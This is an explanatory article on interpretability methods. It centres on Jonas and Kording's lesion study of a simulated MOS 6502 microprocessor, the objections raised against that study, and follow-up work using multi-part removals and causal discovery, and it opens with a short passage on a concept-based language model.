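The main drawback is that developers have to build the model this way from the start. Madsen and colleagues compiled a library of over 33,000 concepts and used a trained annotator to label more than a trillion tokens of text with them. The concept layer takes up 4% of the model's parameters. On benchmarks, Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average for similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of interpretability on performance, because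 the other models had more training. In separate scaling tests, the team found a small loss in performance that did not grow with model size. All of these figures come from the company that makes the model.

An existing model can instead be fine-tuned with masking, which takes less compute but, according to Madsen and colleagues, gives weaker guarantees. Fine-tuning also changes the weights, so the attributions describe the fine-tuned model rather than the original.

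Neither version solves the problem of overdetermination. If a prompt states twice that a customer is in Texas, masking just one of the statements may not change the answer, even though the model has been trained to handle every mask.

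## A simulated microprocessor with transistors removed one at a time

Engineers designed every part of a microprocessor, so researchers who experiment on one can compare their results with a full description of the mechanism. Researchers who patch a language model can measure what a component does to the output, but they have no such description. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) used a simulated old processor to test the methods that neuroscientists apply to brains. They disabled its transistors one at a time and considered how much the results reveal about how the chip works.

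### The chip and its three games

The chip is the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I and the Commodore 64, and a nearly identical version ran the Atari console. Each transistor is a switch whose input voltage controls whether current can pass between its other two terminals. The Visual6502 project dissolved the casings of several chips in acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope and worked out how the chip's 3,510 switching transistors connect. The resulting simulator calculates the state of every transistor and wire accurately enough to run commercial games.

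Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours". They recorded ten seconds of each game with nobody playing, because the simulator was too slow to play on and had no working joystick.

The processor repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it into electrical signals and carries it out, for example by adding two numbers held in *registers*, which store one byte each. The adder is made of one-bit adders, which are made of logic gates, each containing a few transistors. Computer science students learn this hierarchy, and Jonas and Kording used it as their standard of understanding, so a method does well if it leads towards the hierarchy.

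They didn't turn this standard into a score, and they judged the results themselves, already knowing the answer. On his project page, *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation*, Jonas describes the goal as highlighting deficiencies in the "understanding" that such methods produce. The study is therefore better read as a critique than a neutral trial.

### What "removing" a transistor meant

For each transistor, Jonas and Kording held its input high, which kept the transistor permanently on, and then started each game. They counted a game as stopped if the system never drew the game's first frame.

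| Games stopped | Transistors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 1,560 | 44% |
| Two | 200 | 6% |
| One | 186 | 5% |
| None | 1,565 | 45% |

The published counts add up to 3,511, which is one too many, but this hardly affects the results. The simulator has no randomness, so one run per transistor and game gives the exact effect of removing that transistor on that game.

"Removal" is a loose name for this intervention. A NAND gate outputs 0 only when both its inputs are 1, and it has two transistors in a row, one for each input. If the first transistor is stuck on, the output depends only on the second input, whereas if the first transistor is missing, the output is always 1. A game might run with one of these faults and not the other.

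A transistor stuck on can also stop a game that never uses it. Some of the chip's transistors control whether a register puts its contents on a wire shared with other parts. If one of these is stuck on, the register may interfere with everything else on the wire. In that case, the game needs the transistor only to stay off.

A result of zero is just as hard to interpret. If a transistor is already on throughout start-up, keeping it on changes nothing, however important it is. A fault that doesn't show until the second frame also counts as harmless. The results therefore don't show that the 1,565 transistors in the last row are unnecessary.

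### Necessary for a game, but not for that purpose

The 186 transistors that each stopped only one game when removed implement simple functions, such as parts of adders, that any program can use. Jonas and Kording call the finding "grossly misleading" because it suggests that there might be "a Donkey Kong transistor or a Space Invaders transistor".

Part of an adder can seem specific to one game. Suppose a stuck transistor blocks the carry from the fourth binary digit to the fifth, which is needed to add 8 and 8. Suppose also that each of three games does one addition at start-up and stops if the result is wrong.

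| Game | Addition at start-up | Result with the fault | Does the game start? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 + 8 | 0 | No |
| B | 16 + 3 | 19 | Yes |
| C | 4 + 5 | 9 | Yes |

Only game A needs the transistor. If a programmer rewrites game B to get 19 by adding 15 and 4, the sum needs the carry and comes out as 3 without the transistor. Game B then needs the transistor too, although the chip hasn't changed. The transistor's *function* is to help pass on a carry, whichever game is running.

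A part is *necessary* for an outcome if the outcome fails without it, given a particular program, a starting state and a rule for what counts as failure. Its function is how its output depends on its inputs and what the surrounding circuit uses that output for. Jonas and Kording moved towards this distinction when they revised their 2016 preprint, *Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?*, which suggested that one might conclude some transistors were "uniquely responsible" for a game. The published paper changed this to "uniquely necessary".

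The number of transistors that seem to belong to one game also depends on how many games the experimenter tries. By the counts above, removing any one of about 1,755 transistors, on average, stops a given game. About 129 of these can be removed without stopping a second game, and only 62 can be removed without stopping either of the other two. Testing more games could lower this number but not raise it.

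### A perfect score without an explanation

An attribution method that gives each transistor a score of 1 if its fault stops Donkey Kong and 0 otherwise has zero error against the measured effects. That result is fair, because the method correctly predicts what each fault will do. Its scores are enough for someone who wants to know which single faults will stop the game.

But the attribution doesn't describe how the chip works. Each transistor has three yes-or-no results, one per game, which can sort the transistors into at most eight groups, and 89% of them fall into just two. Removing either a transistor in the clock circuit or one that helps to fetch instructions would presumably stop every game, so the two would have identical results despite their different functions. Two differently designed chips could also produce the same results, so an engineer could not recover the design from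 them.

### The other analyses

Most of the other methods only observe the chip. One of them, *Granger causality*, tests whether the past activity of one region improves predictions of another region's future activity.

| Analysis | Result | Comparison with the design |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their wiring | Several "types", including ones that store state and ones that mostly act as inverters | The chip has only one physical type of switching transistor |
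| Tuning to the brightness of the latest pixel | Strong tuning in a few transistors | The five examples in the paper have no direct role in setting brightness |
| Average activity of each region | Rhythms that resemble those in brains | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Granger causality between regions | Some correct links, such as from the registers to the accumulator, which holds results | In Pitfall it missed the link back to the registers, and in Donkey Kong it linked two independent parts of the decoder |
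| Reducing all activity to six patterns | Some patterns follow the clock or the signal for reading and writing memory | Both signals are real, but they explain little of the processing |

Jonas and Kording judge the wiring analysis a little too harshly. An inverter is a real logic gate, so finding inverters recovers a small piece of the hierarchy, although the analysis covered only the region around three registers. The six activity patterns deserve less credit. Jonas and Kording chose six because that number gave the most interpretable results, and they interpreted the patterns by comparing them with 25 signals whose purpose they already knew, which a researcher without the design could not have done.

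### Objections to the study

In *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues accept the results and use them to argue that knowing how to change a system is different from understanding it. They object that Jonas and Kording started at the wrong level. Ten seconds of a game without a player is hardly behaviour, they say, and better data wouldn't have helped without a hypothesis about what the chip has to do. They would first study the game, including the shapes on the screen, the score and the response to the joystick, and then ask how the chip produces them.

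This advice may suit brains better than processors. The same chip runs all three games, so a careful study of Donkey Kong would mostly describe the Donkey Kong program. *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, a personal blog post, describes how engineers design each layer of a computer so that the layers above and below can ignore how it works inside. That separation helps explain why a game's failure reveals so little about the removed transistor. It also limits how far the result generalizes. Nobody designed separate layers into a brain or a trained network, so removing parts of them may reveal more about function.

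Another objection is that three games are too few, and Jonas and Kording largely agree. They suggest making the processor repeat a single mathematical operation while the experimenter disables transistors. With the made-up fault above, 8 + 8 and 15 + 4 would come out wrong while 16 + 3 and 4 + 5 came out right, and an engineer who knew binary arithmetic would soon suspect the carry. This test would still remove one transistor at a time, so much of the trouble in the original experiment comes from measuring only whether a game starts. But someone has to think of binary addition before choosing those sums, and Jonas and Kording acknowledge that they could have searched for adders if they had known that processors contain them.

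The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski calls the comparison with brains "provocative, but misleading" in Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*. Brains vary in their responses and have backup circuits that can take over from damaged ones. Jonas and Kording reply that the chip should be the easier case, since it is deterministic, has one type of transistor and allows any experiment. Backup circuits strengthen their reply for single removals, because other parts can compensate for a missing one and hide its importance, as happens in language models. Whether or not the chip resembles a brain, it is also a counterexample to the idea that knowing the correct effects of removals is enough to explain a mechanism.

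### Removing several parts at once

Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, responded to the microprocessor study by removing parts in combination. They used a network of 19 neurons that plays Space Invaders. It scored an average of 337 points, compared with 148 for random actions. Removing neuron 0 and all 11 of its connections had almost no effect, but removing only its connection to itself did more damage than any other single removal.

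Neuron 0 represents "no action". One input raises its activity and the loop lowers it. Without the loop, the neuron becomes overactive and the agent does nothing too often. If the experimenter also cuts the input, the agent plays well again. Cutting the input alone changes nothing, so removing one component at a time doesn't reveal the input's role.

Fakhar and Hilgetag estimated Shapley values from 1,000 random orders of removal. Neuron 0 ranked first, and the input that excites it had a large negative value. They emphasize that these values measure how much an element contributes, not what it computes. They found the mechanism by looking at the activity of the neurons involved, helped by knowing which action each output neuron stood for.

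Shapley values would probably reveal less about the microprocessor. Suppose a game starts only if all of its roughly 1,755 necessary transistors work, and no combination of the others matters. If transistors are added in random order, each necessary one is equally likely to be the last necessary one added, so each gets a value of about 1/1,755 and the rest get zero. Single removals give the same ranking. The results would differ only where transistors back one another up or one fault cancels another, and even then Shapley values wouldn't identify an adder.

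### Measuring the effect on other transistors

Wang and Kording (2022), in *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series*, used the same simulator but measured a finer outcome. They disturbed one transistor at a time and recorded which others changed during the next half-tick of the processor's clock, rather than whether a game started. They left out transistors whose activity duplicated another's. In the first period they studied, only about 300 of 36,000 transistor pairs showed an effect.

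The effects of disturbing a transistor depended on when it was disturbed. Disturbing transistor 452 at half-tick 960 changed many others, because it acts on a part that connects to the clock register. Disturbing it at half-ticks 704 and 832 changed few or none. Disturbing transistor 134 at half-tick 960 changed nothing, although it has wires leading to other transistors. Therefore, neither a wiring diagram nor a measurement from another moment is enough to predict the effects.

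Wang and Kording used the measured effects to score methods that infer causes from recordings alone. On their main score, a perfect method gets 1 and guessing gets about the share of pairs that have an effect, which was under 1% in the first period. On Donkey Kong, correlation and Granger causality both averaged 0.13. A neural network trained on measured effects in one half of the chip averaged 0.48 on the other half. It also scored 0.44 on Pitfall and 0.49 on Space Invaders, without training on either game. *The Landscape of Causal Discovery Data* (2024) now lists the simulator as a dataset for such tests.

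The network needs many measured effects from the same kind of system before it can replace any measurements. It outputs a list of which transistors affect which others, which is closer to the chip's mechanism than a list of faults that stop a game. To work out the design from this list, someone would still have to recognize, for example, that a particular group of transistors adds numbers.
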